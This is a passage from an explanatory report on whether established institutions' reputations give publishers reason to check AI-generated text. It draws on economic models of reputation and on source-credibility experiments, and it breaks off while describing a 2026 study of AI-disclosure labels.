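# Institutional reputation as a safeguard for AI-generated information

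## The claim that a trusted name protects readers from bad AI output

Institutional reputation is the standing an organisation has with the public because of what it has done before. People rely on it when they cannot check something themselves. They believe a flood warning because the national weather service issued it, and a casualty figure because it appeared in a newspaper they have read for years. A weather service, a newspaper or a search company is a branded intermediary, an organisation with a known name through which the public gets information.

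Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many established information providers have adopted generative AI, software that produces text, images or audio on request. Newsrooms use it for summaries, translations and sometimes whole articles. Public agencies use it to run chatbots, and search companies put its answers above their links. Its text is just as fluent when it is wrong as when it is right, and most readers have no practical way to tell the difference.

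Many people in publishing and research think established institutions can protect readers from bad AI output. The strongest version of their argument is that readers cannot check most AI text, but they can keep track of a few institutions. Those institutions have spent years building reputations that bring in subscribers, customers or public money, and they would lose those reputations by publishing errors. On this view, they have a reason to check AI text before publishing it, and readers who trust the name benefit from the checking without doing it themselves.

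In GBH's *Sorting AI slop from what's real is going to take metadata* (2026), the MIT computer scientist David Karger says that critical reading often amounts to asking whether a story is internally consistent. He expects that habit to fail because AI can make any story consistent. He would rather people ask where a story came from and who says it is true. Nobody has the energy to do that for every item in a feed, so he wants software to carry the judgments of trusted sources to the reader. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a similar point about images before the 2024 US election. In Government Technology's *How the Election Misinformation Landscape Is Shifting*, he said that how real an image looks no longer indicates whether it is authentic, and that people will probably look to the credibility of its source. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, also wants attention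 to move from what someone says to who is saying it, according to The Decoder's *Instagram CEO argues humans must override their instinct to trust*.

*Institutions of epistemic vigilance*, by the cognitive scientists Szegőfi and Heintz, gives the fullest account of how an institution could protect readers from bad information. Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental capacities people use to judge what others tell them, including whether the speaker is competent, whether she has a reason to lie, and whether the story fits with what they already know. These capacities evolved among people who talked face to face and mostly knew one another, and a reader doesn't have time to apply them to every witness, official and stranger behind a day's news. Szegőfi and Heintz argue that some newspapers took over this job. In their hypothetical example, a murder accusation passes from a witness to the police,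 then from a police spokesperson to a reporter, an editor and an editor-in-chief, each of whom checks what the last one passed on. The reader then needs to be vigilant only about the newspaper.

Supporters of the claim also explain why a newspaper would try to be accurate. American penny papers of the nineteenth century sold single copies on street corners, and some profited from made-up stories, such as one about bat people on the Moon. In 1896 Adolph Ochs invested in *The New York Times*, promised nonpartisan and reliable news, and sold it by subscription. Subscribers have a continuing relationship with a paper and can punish it by cancelling. The security technologist Bruce Schneier describes reputation as a security measure that works in the same way. In *Reputation in the Information Age* (2015), he writes that the promise and threat of a change in reputation entice people to be trustworthy.

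Ochs also matched his competitors' one-penny price, so his rising sales don't show how much readers cared about reliability, and the sensational papers stayed in business. Szegőfi and Heintz acknowledge both facts and hold that checking information is neither necessary nor sufficient for a newspaper to succeed. The claim that a trusted name protects readers therefore depends on particular business models and readers.

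Readers who cannot check a text cannot catch the errors for which they are supposed to punish its publisher, and AI makes this problem worse. Somebody else has to catch the errors, such as a rival paper, an auditor, or a person the story misquotes, and news of the failure then has to reach paying readers. Reputation is itself second-hand information. The philosopher Gloria Origgi makes this point in PERITIA's *It's all about reputation now*, arguing that we increasingly value information only after others have filtered and evaluated it, which leaves us dependent on the biased judgments of people we mostly do not know.

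Still, the claim has serious defenders. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) credit a web of institutions with keeping the media broadly accurate. They thought publishers' own controls would plausibly limit the risk of AI errors slipping into the news, though some publishers might fail to set up such controls or see no need for them. They made this point in passing, in an essay about deliberate misinformation that draws mostly on wealthy democracies, so it is better read as an expectation than a finding. Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, is more optimistic. Its *AI increases misinformation and the value of trusted news* (2025) treats credibility as a business asset that gains value as AI-driven misinformation spreads. The group has an interest in promoting this view, but the view may still be right.

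### Whose name, and whose words

Much of the disagreement about the claim comes from running together three situations in which a name and a piece of AI text meet.

In 2025 major newspapers published a summer reading list that AI had generated, an episode that the Reuters Institute (2025) cites in a paper on AI and trust in journalism. The list is an example of published output, meaning AI-generated or AI-assisted text, images or audio that an institution puts out under its own name. A newspaper controls the wording of such a list because it chooses the tool or supplier, decides whether a person reads the result before printing, and can refuse the text or correct it afterwards. A chatbot on a public agency's website is also published output, but the agency has looser control over it. Nobody at the agency reads each answer before a citizen does, and the agency governs the wording only by choosing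 the system, the documents it gives it, and whether to offer a chatbot at all.

If someone asks an AI assistant, a chatbot or search feature that answers in its own words, what happened overnight in a foreign election, it may give a cited answer, such as a paragraph that names the BBC as its source. BBC journalists wrote the report it cites, but they did not write the paragraph, and probably nobody at the BBC will ever see it. The company that runs the assistant controls the wording. In the early months of ChatGPT, a contributor to Chatham House's *ChatGPT has opened a new front in the fake news wars* (2023) objected that a reader had no idea whether a response came from the BBC, the QAnon conspiracy movement or a Russian bot. Citations partly answer that complaint, but they create a new difficulty because the reader sees the BBC's name and cannot tell, without opening the link, whether the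 BBC's report supports the sentence.

Few readers have much reason to open the source. Policy Circle's *In the era of AI-generated news, readers value trust over customised content* describes how the AI overviews at the top of search results repackage publishers' work so conveniently that readers don't always need to click through. A central worry in Tech Policy Press' *AI trustwashing changes how consumers judge credibility* is that even an assistant that lists several perspectives combines them into one answer. That answer can name two newspapers without showing that they disagree.

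The remaining case is an answer that a technology company sells under its own brand. Someone asks Gemini how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and Gemini replies without naming anyone, so the only name the reader sees is Google's. Google controls the wording by training the model, writing its standing instructions and filtering the results, though no Google employee wrote or read that particular answer. The company has a reputation to lose, but it is less clear that the reputation is for accuracy, because people may value a search company for speed and convenience and forgive its other faults. A.G. Sulzberger, publisher of *The New York Times*, complained in GXpress' *Power without responsibility* (2026) that AI companies are becoming central to public information without accepting a duty to see that the public gets trustworthy news. His newspaper competes with those companies and he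 accuses them of theft, so he is not neutral, but his point about duty does not depend on his motives.

The claim fits best when an organisation publishes AI output under its own name, because it also controls the wording. When an AI answer cites an institution, the institution's name makes the answer believable, but a different company could correct it. Editorial responsibility, the ultimate legal responsibility of a named person or organisation for published content, is also easier to assign in some of these cases than in others.

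### What the terms mean

Trust is a person's state of mind, while trustworthiness is a quality of whatever they are trusting. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) gives the most common definition of trust in AI research, a willingness to be vulnerable to what a system does under uncertainty. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), trustworthiness covers properties such as competence and reliability, which a system has or lacks regardless of how its users feel about it. The trustworthiness of a newspaper's AI summaries depends mainly on how often they are accurate, and also on how readily the newspaper corrects the ones that are not.

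Psychologists usually break the qualities that earn trust into ability, benevolence and integrity. Philosophers put more weight on the truster's inability to monitor the person she trusts, according to the review *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025). That inability describes the newspaper reader's position fairly well. Philosophers also dispute whether software is the kind of thing one can trust at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Karen Jones's 1996 view that we can rely on machinery but can trust only agents with wills, among which she included firms and government bodies. On this view, the claim about trusted names is attractive because readers need to trust only the newspaper that chose to use a language model, not the model itself.

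Credibility is narrower than trust. Source credibility is how expert and honest people judge a source to be. Message credibility is how believable people judge a particular article or claim to be, apart from what they think of its publisher. On the scale in *Measuring message credibility*, people rate how well the adjectives "accurate," "authentic" and "believable" describe a piece of news. The paper treats media credibility as a separate concept. A reader can think highly of a newspaper and find today's front-page story hard to believe, or the reverse. Both source and message credibility are readers' judgments, so no number of credibility ratings can establish whether a text is correct.

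Trust transfer, an idea from research on early online commerce, is the extension of trust in a known institution to something new that bears its name. *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction* (Stewart and Zhang, 2002) defines it as basing initial trust in an unknown target on that target's relationship with something already trusted, such as a well-known organisation. The paper concerns hyperlinks between websites and the direction of those links. Direction matters for AI too. A newspaper vouches for an AI summary when it prints one, but not for an AI assistant's answer that cites the newspaper. A hurried reader may treat the two alike.

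What a reader ought to want is appropriate transfer, trust transfer that rises and falls with how accurate the institution's AI output is. The notion borrows from research on automation, where engineers have long asked when the operator of a machine should rely on it. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for measuring people's trust in AI systems, turns the question into simple arithmetic. Let H be an estimate of how much the person trusts the system and M an estimate of how trustworthy the system is. The gap is

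Δ = H − M

and the designers pick a threshold, τ, for how large a gap they will tolerate. If Δ lies between −τ and τ, the person's trust is well calibrated. Above τ the person over-trusts, and below −τ the person under-trusts. Riskier settings call for a smaller τ.

Suppose that 95 in 100 AI summaries at Paper A are accurate, and 70 in 100 at Paper B, and that a reader expects 90 in 100 from both. With τ set at 10, her gap of −5 at Paper A counts as well calibrated, and her gap of +20 at Paper B counts as over-trust. But *appropriate* transfer requires more than a small gap. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) states the stricter condition that trust in a system is appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The reader's trust in Paper A does not meet this condition, because she trusts both papers equally regardless of how accurate their summaries are, and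 would trust Paper A just as much if its summaries got worse. Researchers typically test for this condition by changing how reliable a tool is and watching whether people's reliance on it changes too. A survey that only asks people how much they trust a newspaper's AI cannot show whether the condition is met.

### Two ways for transfer to go wrong

A reader can trust poor AI output because of the name above it. She might, for example, ask a bookshop for a novel that does not exist because it was on a holiday reading list in her newspaper. Researchers call this overtrust, and *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) links it to misuse of a technology. People who worry about trusted names on AI text usually have this failure in mind. There is reason to expect it, because a newspaper earns its reputation through the work of reporters and editors, and its name stays the same if AI replaces part of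 that work.

The opposite failure is to reject sound output because it is labeled as AI. Suppose a weather service sends out an accurate flood warning with a label disclosing that AI made or helped make it. A resident who distrusts AI stays at home and could die as a result. This is undertrust, which leads to disuse and gets less attention than overtrust.

A trusted name can raise a reader's trust while an AI label lowers it. The two effects may even cancel out and leave her with about the right amount of trust, though the quality of the text played no part. Trust is valuable to the person who places it only if it is well placed, as Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?* argues, and misplaced trust can be quite valuable to people in the business of duping others.

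### Three tests

The claim that a trusted name protects readers is really several claims, and it can fail at any of them.

A newspaper's name does not help readers if they stop trusting its text once they learn that AI wrote it, however good the text is.

Whether AI output deserves trust depends on the text and the checking behind it, even when the name on it is genuine. Princeton CITP's *Holding the Line* makes this distinction using a photograph of a missile remnant outside a school. Investigators can establish that the photograph is real and still not know whose missile it was. Similarly, a summary can come from the newspaper whose name it bears and still be wrong.

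A reputational penalty is the loss of readers, revenue or standing that an institution suffers after a failure becomes known. Without some such penalty, an institution's accuracy this year is a weak guide to its accuracy next year, since it could cut back its checking and keep its readers. When an AI answer cites its sources, readers may also penalize the wrong party, for example by blaming a broadcaster for a sentence that an AI company's software wrote.

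Experiments that put different names or AI disclosure labels on the same text provide evidence on whether trust in an institution carries over to its AI output. Surveys provide less direct evidence. Audits, which compare AI output with the facts or with the source it names, provide evidence on whether the output deserves trust. Evidence on whether institutions face consequences for bad output comes from field studies of subscriptions and readership, the record of known failures, and the law on who is responsible for AI text.

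## Theory: when a reputation gives a publisher reason to check AI text

Economists have long argued that sellers supply quality buyers cannot inspect before paying because they want those buyers to come back. A restaurant can save money by serving old fish, but it loses the diners who fall ill and the people they warn. If those customers are worth more than the saving, the restaurant buys fresh fish. The hope that a newspaper will check AI text before printing it rests on the same reasoning.

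### What a seller has to lose

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the threat of losing customers is enough to make a firm keep its promises. In their model, buyers freely tell one another about quality, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them. The model also assumes that no court enforces the firm's promises and that its managers care only about money.

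Even with such well-informed buyers, a firm that sells at cost will cheat. It makes no profit from honest dealing, so it loses nothing when its customers leave, and until then it keeps the difference between the price of good products and the cost of bad ones. Klein and Leffler argue that a firm stays honest when cheating would forfeit a continuing profit whose present value exceeds the one-time gain. Buyers therefore have to pay more than the product costs to make, and Klein and Leffler liken the extra to "protection money." Competition would normally eliminate this profit, but in their account firms spend it on signs, advertising and other assets that serve as a kind of collateral, because they become worthless if the firm loses its reputation.

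The economist Carl Shapiro calculated how large the extra has to be. In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), a working paper that became a journal article in 1983, new firms have to sell good products at the price of poor ones until they have proved themselves, and the later premium repays them. If r is the interest rate per period and d is the chance that buyers notice a product's true quality in a given period, his equations give

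premium = (r/d) × (extra cost of good quality)

At an interest rate of 5%, a firm whose buyers always notice faults needs a premium of only 5% of what quality costs it. If buyers notice one fault in fifty, the premium must be two and a half times that cost. The firm also needs a higher premium when buyers take a long time to notice a fault, are slow to change their minds, or rarely buy the product.

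People buy a daily newspaper often, so its reputation gives it more reason to avoid errors. That incentive is weaker for faults that are hard to see even after purchase, a category in which Shapiro includes safety features. For example, someone who reads a wrong drug dosage in a health article but never needs the drug never finds out that it was wrong.

### The checking condition

A small invented example turns this reasoning into a rule for publishers. A publisher earns a margin m each year from AI text, before the cost of checking. Checking costs c a year and catches every error. If the publisher doesn't check, there is a chance d each year that people notice the errors and blame the publisher. From then on, it permanently loses a share L of its margin and keeps publishing unchecked text. A pound next year is worth δ pounds today.

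A publisher that always checks earns m − c every year, and the present value of that is

(m − c)/(1 − δ)

Call the value of not checking V. It consists of this year's margin plus the discounted value of next year's position. That position is V again if nobody has noticed, and a reduced margin for ever if somebody has:

V = m + δ[(1 − d)V + d(1 − L)m/(1 − δ)]

Solving for V gives

V = m[(1 − δ) + δd(1 − L)] / [(1 − δ)(1 − δ + δd)]

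Checking pays when its value is at least V. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ)/m and rearranging leaves

c/m ≤ δdL/(1 − δ + δd)

The right-hand side is the largest share of its margin that a publisher interested only in money would spend on checking. When L is 1, the rule is Shapiro's premium written another way.

With δ at 0.95 and d at 0.02, the limit is 28% of margin if exposure would cost the publisher its entire margin, and 1.4% if exposure would cost it 5% of its margin. The lower limit may not pay for a single editor.

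| Chance per year that people notice and blame the publisher (d) | Limit if it loses everything (L = 1) | Limit if it loses 5% (L = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 28% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 66% | 3.3% |
| 100% | 95% | 4.8% |

The right-hand column barely changes after a certain point because the limit can never exceed δL. If readers forgive easily, even certain exposure gives the publisher little reason to check, but if many readers would leave, a modest improvement in detection gives it much more reason.

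The example overstates the power of reputation in some ways, because real checking misses errors and readers who leave sometimes come back. But it also leaves out the many editors who care about accuracy for its own sake and will check even when it doesn't pay. Klein and Leffler assumed there were no such people so they could study financial incentives alone.

### What cheap text does to each quantity

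AI lowers the cost of writing a paragraph, but someone still has to ring the hospital to confirm the number of injured. If a publisher doubles its output of AI text, the cost of checking it all doubles. People would also notice more errors, which might raise d from 2% to 4% a year. The limit would then rise from 28% to 43% of margin. Because that is an increase of only about half, checking becomes harder to justify unless readers also pay more.

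AI could raise or lower the margin m. Cheaper writing raises it at first, but free AI summaries of the same events may make readers less willing to pay for any publisher's version. Klein and Leffler thought brand names were unlikely to keep firms honest where a cheating firm can greatly expand output at little extra cost. They calculated that at an interest rate of 5%, a high enough price can keep firms honest as long as cheating doesn't raise output more than about twentyfold. Most goods easily meet this condition, but a website can publish twenty times as many AI articles almost overnight. Selling them is harder for a subscription newspaper, which cannot charge its readers twenty times as much, so the warning applies more strongly to sites that depend on advertising and search traffic.

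The share L depends partly on whether readers have a better alternative. If rival outlets use the same AI tools and make the same mistakes, readers gain nothing by switching. A public agency is an extreme case, since someone misled by the tax office's chatbot cannot file her taxes with a different agency. The agency's reason to check has to come from law, politics or professional pride.

The discount factor δ falls when a publisher doubts it will survive. A 10% chance each year of closing for unrelated reasons lowers δ to about 0.86 and the limit from 28% to 11%. Klein and Leffler showed that if buyers know which period will be a firm's last, they expect it to cheat then, which removes its incentive not to cheat in the period before, and so on back to the first. The incentive can survive if the date is uncertain. However, many local newspapers are in decline, and a failing paper is the most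 tempted to replace reporters with unchecked AI.

Because so much depends on L and d, some people would rather set them directly. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues, 2025) proposes that creators stake money on their factual claims and that a paid jury decide which claims hold up. The stake would be a cash version of Klein and Leffler's collateral. The proposal is exploratory, and nobody has yet shown that such juries would get the facts right.

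### Which errors people notice

A model of news media helps explain which errors readers are more likely to notice. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2005), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro show that a newspaper may distort its reports even when it wants a reputation for accuracy and its readers want only the truth.

If readers are 70% sure that a new policy is working, a perfectly informed newspaper would report that it is working in 70% of such cases. An ordinary newspaper, whose information is right 80% of the time, would honestly report this in only 62% of cases, because some of its contrary findings are mistakes. A report that contradicts readers is a sign of an ordinary newspaper, so the ordinary newspaper can improve its reputation by imitating the perfectly informed one. In the equilibrium that Gentzkow and Shapiro focus on, it suppresses about a fifth of its contrary findings if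 readers never learn the truth. The distortion shrinks as readers become more likely to learn the truth later, and disappears once that chance is high enough. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expect less bias in weather forecasts and sports predictions than in reports from a foreign war.

The model concerns deliberate slant, but its account of how readers reason also applies to machine error. An AI summary that gives the wrong day for a mayor's resignation reads like any other story, whereas one that says the mayor resigned to become an astronaut makes people look for the source. Language models are good at producing plausible errors, so d may be much lower for everyday AI mistakes than the publicity given to absurd ones suggests.

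Rival newspapers raise d, the chance that an error comes out, because they can expose each other's errors. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that this works when the outlets have different owners, and that several outlets with one owner may do no better than a single paper. But competition also weakens the incentive to check, because it reduces the profit that a publisher would lose when an error comes out.

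The closest thing to a formal model of reputation when AI makes text easy to produce is about research papers. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) treats an author's reputation as the probability that a paper of hers is correct. Readers can ignore each paper, check it, or trust it unchecked. If a correct paper is worth 1 to a reader, trusting an incorrect one does damage of 2, and checking takes effort equivalent to 0.2, readers ignore authors who are right less than 20% of the time, trust those who are right at least 90% of the time, and check everyone in between.

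When writing takes less effort, more papers compete for the same hours of attention, so each check means leaving more papers unread. When the model's checking cost is 0.5, readers check only authors who are right between 50% and 75% of the time. As the effort of writing approaches zero, so does the share of papers that anyone checks, and readers believe every author with a reputation above two-thirds without checking and ignore the rest. The reverse happens if AI reduces the effort of checking proportionally faster than the effort of writing.

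Kuhle takes each author's reliability as given, so nobody in his model grows careless when readers stop checking, as Klein and Leffler's firms would. Together, the two models imply that the publishers with the best names get the least scrutiny and therefore have the weakest reason to keep checking AI text. If d falls from 2% to 0.2% for such a publisher, its limit drops from 28% of margin to under 4%. It may help that in news, unlike in research, rivals and media critics watch famous publications more closely than obscure ones. Whether their attention outweighs readers' trust is an empirical question.

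Kuhle also considers readers who stop relying on individual papers and instead ask an AI to summarize the majority view. If careful authors are independently right 80% of the time, the summary is reliable as long as fewer than 37.5% of the papers repeat one AI model's answer. Above that share, the majority is wrong whenever the AI is wrong. Similarly, if several news outlets ran summaries from the same model, this would remove the disagreement between outlets that would have alerted anyone to an error.

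### An old name on a new product

A newspaper that launches AI summaries under its own name, rather than a new one, is doing what economists call umbrella branding, which means selling more than one product under a single name. Theories of umbrella branding explain when it would be reasonable for readers to extend their trust in the newspaper to the summaries.

Wernerfelt (1988), in *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality*, treats an established brand name as a bond that a firm posts when it puts the name on a new product. If the new product is bad, buyers may conclude that the old one is bad too, so the firm is risking the old product's profits. A firm that knows its new product is poor has reason not to share the name, and buyers can therefore read a shared name as a sign of quality.

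Luís Cabral reaches a similar result in a different way in *Stretching firm and brand reputation* (2000). In his model, each firm has a single level of quality that applies to everything it makes. The firm knows its own quality, but customers have to infer it from how the products perform. A good firm expects its new product to do well and improve the old one's reputation, so it uses the same name for both, while a weak firm fears exposure and picks a new name. His example is Canon, which built its reputation on cameras and put its name on photocopiers in the 1970s. He also cites evidence that customers connect products in this way. For example, after reports of sudden acceleration in the Audi 5000 in 1986, demand also fell for the Audi Quattro.

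Canon's name was informative to photocopier buyers because making a good photocopier takes much the same skills as making a good camera. A newspaper's reputation is less informative about its AI summaries. Its record shows that its reporters call people and its editors ask hard questions, and the errors its readers know about are the kind that hurried reporters make. A language model may attribute a real quotation to the wrong person or merge two court cases into one, and readers can learn little about how often that happens from a long record of careful reporting. Cabral says his result depends crucially on the qualities of a firm's products being positively correlated.

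He also conjectures that firms will put their names on new products more readily when the link between products is weaker, since a failure would then do less harm to the original's reputation. If he is right, established names could spread across AI products just as those names become a weaker guide to the products' quality. His model assumes that the firm knows how good its new product is, but an editor who has bought a summarizing tool may know little more about its quality than her readers do.

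*Linking reputations through umbrella branding* (Miklós-Thal, 2012) finds that a shared name can credibly signal to buyers that two products' qualities are linked, but not that they are high. Wernerfelt has had doubts about his own assumption that sharing a name costs more than creating a new one, and a publisher can put its masthead above an AI summary for next to nothing. In *On Brand Extension as a Signal of Product Quality* (2012), Wernerfelt accepts the marketing scholar Sridhar Moorthy's finding that the signal is hard to sustain when sharing is cheap. He replies that the indirect costs, such as the risk to the old product, must be substantial, since marketing managers so often describe their intentions in terms of signalling.

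A newspaper can restore some of the link between its reputation and its AI text by having the editors who earned that reputation check the text. Its reputation is then still evidence of how good the checking is, because the checking hasn't changed. This gives readers good reason to extend their trust to the AI text, but only to text that the editors actually check. The argument therefore still depends on whether checking is worthwhile for the newspaper.

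*Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality* (2004) shows that when the chance of detecting low quality is in an intermediate range, selling two products under one name can lead a firm to produce high quality where separate names would not. Klein and Leffler had identified the advantage earlier. If customers punish a diversified firm by abandoning its whole range, poor quality in one product puts sales of all the others at risk. If a newspaper earns 5% of its margin from AI summaries, its incentive to check them depends mainly on how much of the other 95% it would lose if readers left over bad ones.

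### Paying for other publishers' mistakes

People often remember a scandal but forget who was responsible. A reader may recall that a newspaper once recommended books that didn't exist, and trust all newspapers a little less. Klein and Leffler note in passing that when buyers cannot tell which firm made a product, poor quality reduces sales for the whole industry, not only for the firm at fault.

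Under the checking condition, a publisher has less reason to check AI text when readers don't know who was responsible for a failure. Suppose there are ten similar publishers, and a failure by one costs the trade an amount equal to one publisher's whole margin. If readers know who was responsible, that publisher loses its whole margin, so it would have been willing to spend up to 28% of its margin on checking. If they don't, the loss falls evenly on all ten, so the publisher loses a tenth of its margin and would have been willing to spend only up to 2.8%. All ten would be better off if each spent more on checking, but none gains enough from its own spending to do so.

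*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1993, published as an article in 1996) shows how such a group can get stuck with a bad reputation. In the model, people are honest, dishonest or opportunistic, and each deals with a series of partners who know only part of that person's record. If partners could see no individual records, members of the group would have no reason to behave well, and if they could see every record perfectly, the group's reputation wouldn't matter. When they see part of each record, either of two outcomes can sustain itself. In one, partners trust anyone without a known blemish, so a clean record is worth keeping. In the other, partners suspect everyone, so a clean record brings no benefit, and opportunists cheat, which justifies the suspicion.

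In Tirole's model, a single bad episode can permanently turn trust in a group into suspicion. Newcomers are then distrusted because of what earlier members did, so they gain too little from honesty to behave well, and their conduct passes the distrust on to the next generation. A crackdown lasting one period may not undo the damage. Tirole applied the model to corruption, and his results depend on fairly specific assumptions, including that partners cannot tell newcomers from long-standing members. That assumption fits newspapers less well, because readers can see a paper's name and founding date. Still, a small outlet that checks every AI-generated sentence will struggle to profit from its care if readers already believe that all AI news is unreliable.

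Tirole also considered incentives within firms. A car buyer doesn't know who tightened the bolts, so the worker's incentive to do it properly comes from the manufacturer, which can fire him. Similarly, an editor can discipline a reporter whom readers may never have heard of. The threat of being fired gives a language model no such incentive. The publisher can still replace the model's supplier or discipline the person who used the model, but only if it can trace the error to one of them.

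### When the publisher cannot do the checking

The checking condition assumes that whoever pays for checking also bears the loss from skipping it. Cited answers break that assumption because only the AI company can check them, while surveys suggest that some of the blame for errors may fall on the cited newspaper. The most the AI company will spend on accuracy falls in proportion to the blame that others receive, so if half of its expected loss shifts to the sources it cites, that limit is halved.

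Klein and Leffler discuss an older version of the problem, in which independent shops with no stake in a manufacturer's trademark can damage it by handling the product badly. One remedy is to give the shops something to lose. Coors beer was unpasteurized and needed refrigeration, and the company appears to have given wholesalers exclusive territories and set minimum retail prices so that carrying Coors was profitable enough for sellers to keep it cold.

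A newspaper that licenses its articles to an AI company can try something similar by writing accuracy terms into the contract and threatening to end it. A newspaper that is cited without a contract cannot make that threat. The situation also differs from the usual one, in which one firm's name supports another's product. Choi and Peitz describe research on reputable retailers who vouch for a supplier's quality, but those retailers choose what to stock, while a newspaper does not choose the AI answers that cite it.

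Misplaced blame also weakens the newspaper's incentive to check its own work. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that a faulty AI answer citing the newspaper will ruin its reputation, however careful it has been. This reduces the value of the future to a careful publisher as much as a 5% chance of closure would. With d at 2% and L at 1, the most the newspaper has reason to spend on checking its own AI text falls from 28% of margin to 16%.

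An AI company that answers under its own name, without citing anyone, takes the blame for its errors. By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, a company like Google should be careful because it has a large and profitable range of products to lose. But that range gives it a reason to be careful only if people who get a wrong answer from its AI also stop using its maps and email.

### What the theory leaves to be measured

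The theory does not include values for the numbers it depends on. Publishers know roughly what checking costs them and what they earn, though few publish separate figures for AI text. The chance that anyone notices an error, d, is harder to find out because unnoticed errors leave no record. Audits can count the errors in a sample of published output or cited answers, and comparing that count with the number that became public would give a rough estimate of d.

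Estimating L requires cases in which a failure became known and someone tracked what readers did next. A publisher can also gain from care when readers who have learned how hard AI fakes are to spot value a reliable source more. A field experiment at the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and several well-documented failures provide estimates of L and of this gain.

Research on shared names adds two more quantities. The first is how closely the accuracy of an institution's AI output tracks that of its older work, which determines whether its name is informative at all. The second is how much of the blame for an error falls on the party that could have prevented it.

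## Experiments that vary whose name is on AI text

The simplest way to measure the effect of a name is to put different names on the same text and compare people's reactions. Psychologists did this long before AI could write articles. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a Yale history course four short articles on issues of the time. One was about whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some students saw it attributed to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and others to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Almost 94% of the class had earlier rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with about 1% for *Pravda*.

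The students answered questions about their opinions before reading, just afterwards and four weeks later. Just afterwards, the net shift towards an article's position (the share of cases in which a student moved towards it minus the share in which a student moved away) was 23 percentage points under a trusted name and 6.6 points under a distrusted one. Students did about equally well on a quiz about the facts in both conditions, so they had taken in the distrusted articles but were less persuaded by them. Only 61 students attended all three sessions, and on one topic, the future of cinemas, the distrusted source was slightly more persuasive. Hovland and Weiss didn't test articles without a named source, so they couldn't tell how much of the difference came from trusted names increasing persuasion and how much from distrusted names reducing it. They suspected that distrusted names accounted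 for most of it.

Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. The net shift had fallen by about 11 points for trusted sources and risen by 7 for distrusted ones, to roughly 12 and 14 points. Hovland and Weiss thought that people gradually stop connecting what they remember with where they read it. Just after reading, about nine in ten students could name an article's source, but a month later only 55% to 77% could, depending on the group. This forgetting also weakens reputational penalties. Someone who learns in June that a story she read in May was wrong may not remember which publisher to blame.

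A name can make people believe a text without helping them tell true from false. In *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020) tested whether showing a headline's publisher helps people judge its accuracy. They showed 562 Americans 24 real headlines in the style of a Facebook feed, half of them true. Some participants saw no publisher, some saw its web address in small grey type, and some saw a large banner with its logo. Showing the publisher did not significantly change how accurate people thought the headlines were, whether the headlines were true or false. In a larger sample of 1,845 people, Dias and colleagues also found no difference between the grey type and the banner.

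Their explanation is that people could usually guess from a headline whether it came from a publisher they trusted. Headlines that looked believable without a name mostly came from trusted publishers, and far-fetched ones mostly came from distrusted ones. Across 600 headlines from 60 websites, the correlation between a headline's plausibility and trust in its publisher was 0.53 in one sample and 0.43 in another. In a final experiment with 2,007 people, the name mattered only when it clashed with the headline. A distrusted site's name made a believable headline seem less accurate, and a trusted name made an unlikely headline seem more accurate.

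This pattern is worrying for AI errors published under a trusted name. A newspaper's name does little to make a plausible error more believable, because readers would have believed it anyway, but it does more for an implausible error that might otherwise have made them stop and look for the source. Dias and colleagues used headlines from before today's language models, few of them unlikely ones from trusted outlets, so extending the pattern to AI errors is a guess. If it does extend to them, a trusted name weakens readers' own suspicion of implausible claims, which is one of the few defences they have.

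Showing publishers' names could also do more good now than when Dias and colleagues studied it. They checked 120 believable headlines from distrusted sites and found that 65 were true and 34 contained some falsehood, with no evidence either way on the other 21. Displaying the publisher would have turned people against more true headlines than false ones. If fake-news sites now use AI to write believable falsehoods in bulk, a larger share of such headlines may be false.

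### Outlets that use AI

Few experiments vary both the outlet and the use of AI. *Machine Authorship In Situ* (Liu and Wei, 2019) did so with 355 people. Its eight versions of the news varied the purported writer (a person or a machine), the outlet (*The New York Times* or Fox News) and the type of story (spot news, which reports an event, or interpretive news, which explains what the event means). The topics were Obamacare, LGBT rights and the admission of refugees.

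Participants generally found machine-written news more objective and less emotionally involving, but thought the machine less expert than a human writer. The size and direction of the effect depended on the outlet. Participants trusted the *Times* more than Fox on these issues, and machine authorship made the *Times*'s news seem more objective but further lowered their opinion of the Fox writer's trustworthiness and expertise. Machine authorship also increased a story's credibility more in the genre that took more effort to process, presumably interpretive news.

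On this evidence, AI use seems to amplify an outlet's existing reputation. If that is generally true, a trusted newspaper could adopt AI with little damage to its standing, while a distrusted one would lose standing even if its AI text were better. That would count against the idea that careful outlets earn better reputations.

However, the evidence for such a broad conclusion is thin. The experiment divided 355 people among eight versions, or about 44 people for each. The *Times* and Fox News differ in many ways besides how much these participants trusted them, and a more conservative sample might have produced the reverse pattern. The experiment also predates today's language models. News-writing bots at the time mostly filled templates with data such as sports scores and company earnings. Readers in 2018 could reasonably think of such bots as dull and rigid, but they had little reason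 to worry that the bots would invent quotations.

*Are all uses of AI created equal?* (Merle, Schneider and Krueger, 2026) tested a comparison that fits current newsrooms better. Its 415 American participants read a story of about 120 words on a clothing trend at a fashion show. For half of them it appeared as a Reuters report, and for the other half as a post on the company blog of Big Valley Marketing. A notice by the headline described the story as "AI-influenced," "AI-assisted" or "AI-generated," and a footnote explained the terms.

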